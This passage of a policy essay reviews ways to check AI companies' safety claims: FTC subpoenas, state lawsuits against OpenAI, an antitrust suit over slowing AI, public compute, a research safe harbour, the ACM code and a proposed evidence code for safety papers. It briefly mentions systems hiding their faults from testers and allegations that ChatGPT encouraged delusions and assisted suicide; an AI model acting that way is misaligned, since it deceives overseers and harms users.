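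This arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because most of the people who oversee OpenAI's mission also sit on its company board. But the trustees' power to replace directors is meant for a crisis and is not a remedy for a misleading paragraph in a system card. Going public may do more to prevent misleading claims. Investors who buy shares relying on a false statement in the prospectus can sue over their losses, so lawyers now have a reason to check some of Anthropic's claims before it makes them. However, they will be checking for harm to investors rather than harm to the public.

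### Regulators and courts

Public authorities can demand documents that a company would not volunteer. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

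The commission is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it investigate whether a company misled customers about a model's safety. It has no general power to decide whether the model is safe enough to sell. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

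Some people will suspect the administration of other motives because it is already fighting Anthropic in court. The commission also subpoenaed OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, and that is some evidence against the suspicion. Still, the suspicion shows that public trust in a regulator matters as well as its powers.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did in June. Tech Policy Press reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states. The courts have not yet decided the cases.

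Lawsuits can expose evidence no matter who wins, as they did with the tobacco companies' internal files. But cases take years, and the parties can settle before a trial. Legal risk also gives companies a reason to write less, because critics can use a detailed account of a model's faults as evidence, and a vague model card contains fewer statements they could prove false. Rules that require disclosure, like California's, make it harder for companies to benefit from saying little.

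### The price of agreeing to slow down

Competition law can also discourage restraint. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

A company may delay a product for almost any reason, but American antitrust law normally treats an agreement among competitors to delay with suspicion, because it limits what customers can buy. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule in the National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code that forbade members to compete on price for a contract. The society had argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could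 not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

The subscribers still have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives would not normally be enough. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and it gives lawyers a reason to keep safety staff at different companies from comparing plans. Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

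Caution about antitrust exemptions is reasonable, because the leading companies would profit from any agreement that also held back smaller competitors. Outside evaluators could reduce the need for an exemption, because companies that let the same evaluator check their conduct would not have to show their plans to each other. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, companies have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to build less.

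### Computers for universities

Universities could check more company claims if they had more computing power. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, and it has since supported several hundred projects. The pilot combines government supercomputers with donations, including $30 million worth of technology from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft. Researchers who use it to work independently of the industry therefore still rely partly on the industry's resources.

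Even the full $2.6 billion programme that a task force proposed in 2023 would not let universities build rival frontier models. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities should concentrate on judging the quality of research, tracking where results come from, and acting as a counterweight to private interests, rather than trying to build such models.

A modest public resource could be enough to test open-weight models or repeat a training method on a small scale. It would not help a professor study a model whose weights and training data are secret. The number of projects also does not show how many of them tested a company's claims, but a funder could easily start to record that.

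### A right to test

Guaranteed access would deal with that secrecy more directly. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked AI companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith. Many companies' terms forbid users from trying to make a model misbehave, although researchers often have to do this to find its faults. Several companies give academics free credits, but the companies choose who gets them.

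A safe harbour would be cheap, but criminals could pose as researchers, so companies would need an independent body to vet applicants. The safe harbour would also cover only what outsiders can learn by sending requests to a model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that a model can perform very differently depending on the software around it. Companies have good security reasons not to send weights to hundreds of universities, but they could let approved researchers run tests on company machines.

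The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is a precedent for making access compulsory. It requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data, and public officials, not the platforms, decide which researchers can see data that is not public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. But compulsory access can take years to introduce. The Act's rules on non-public data came into force only in October 2025.

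### Does a professional code change anything?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computer scientists, last revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code requires members to avoid harm and to give thorough evaluations of computer systems, including their possible risks. A researcher under pressure to soften a system card could cite the code to her manager.

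The ACM's code of ethics may have little force. The ACM can expel a member who breaks it, but nobody needs to be a member to work on AI, whereas a doctor who loses her licence can't practise. There is also some evidence that the code makes little difference to decisions. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas about software. The answers of participants who saw the code first did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

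That experiment tested only whether reading a code changes people's immediate answers to invented cases. A code might still help a group of employees who object together, or a court deciding what a careful engineer would have done. Licensing AI researchers would give a code more force, but it would also let the licensing board exclude outsiders, and many useful critics of AI are not engineers.

### Stricter rules for safety papers

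*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code for evidence instead of conduct. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and judge it by its average performance. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even in the worst case and perhaps while the system is hiding its faults. Passing a test 99.9% of the time may be impressive in most AI research, but in safety research the 0.1% of failures matter most.

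The code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured account of uncertainty. Studies are scored on a three-level scale for how well they meet each one. Navaie adds four levels of disclosure, so that researchers need not make dangerous or commercially confidential details public. The code aims to make safety claims easier to check, not to certify any model as safe.

In a pilot, Navaie looked for signs of good practice in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from 0 to about 28%. Independent checks could therefore be absent from alignment papers altogether or present in a quarter of them.

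The measure is also harsher than it looks, because other teams usually replicate a result after the paper is published, too late for the paper to cite them. Searching for later studies that tested each claim would be fairer. Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and plans a study of at least 30 with a second person to check the coding. A separate trial of the scoring scale on eight papers gave an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is good evidence that people can apply the scale consistently, but not that applying it makes research more reliable.

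Using the code would take researchers time, and the first laboratory to adopt it could be at a disadvantage, since its failures would be on record while its competitors' stayed hidden. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem, and designed the scale for conferences and funders as well as laboratories. A conference could reject a safety paper that reported no outside check. It can't do that to a company that publishes its safety claims only in a system card, but a regulator or a large customer could ask for the same evidence before accepting those claims.
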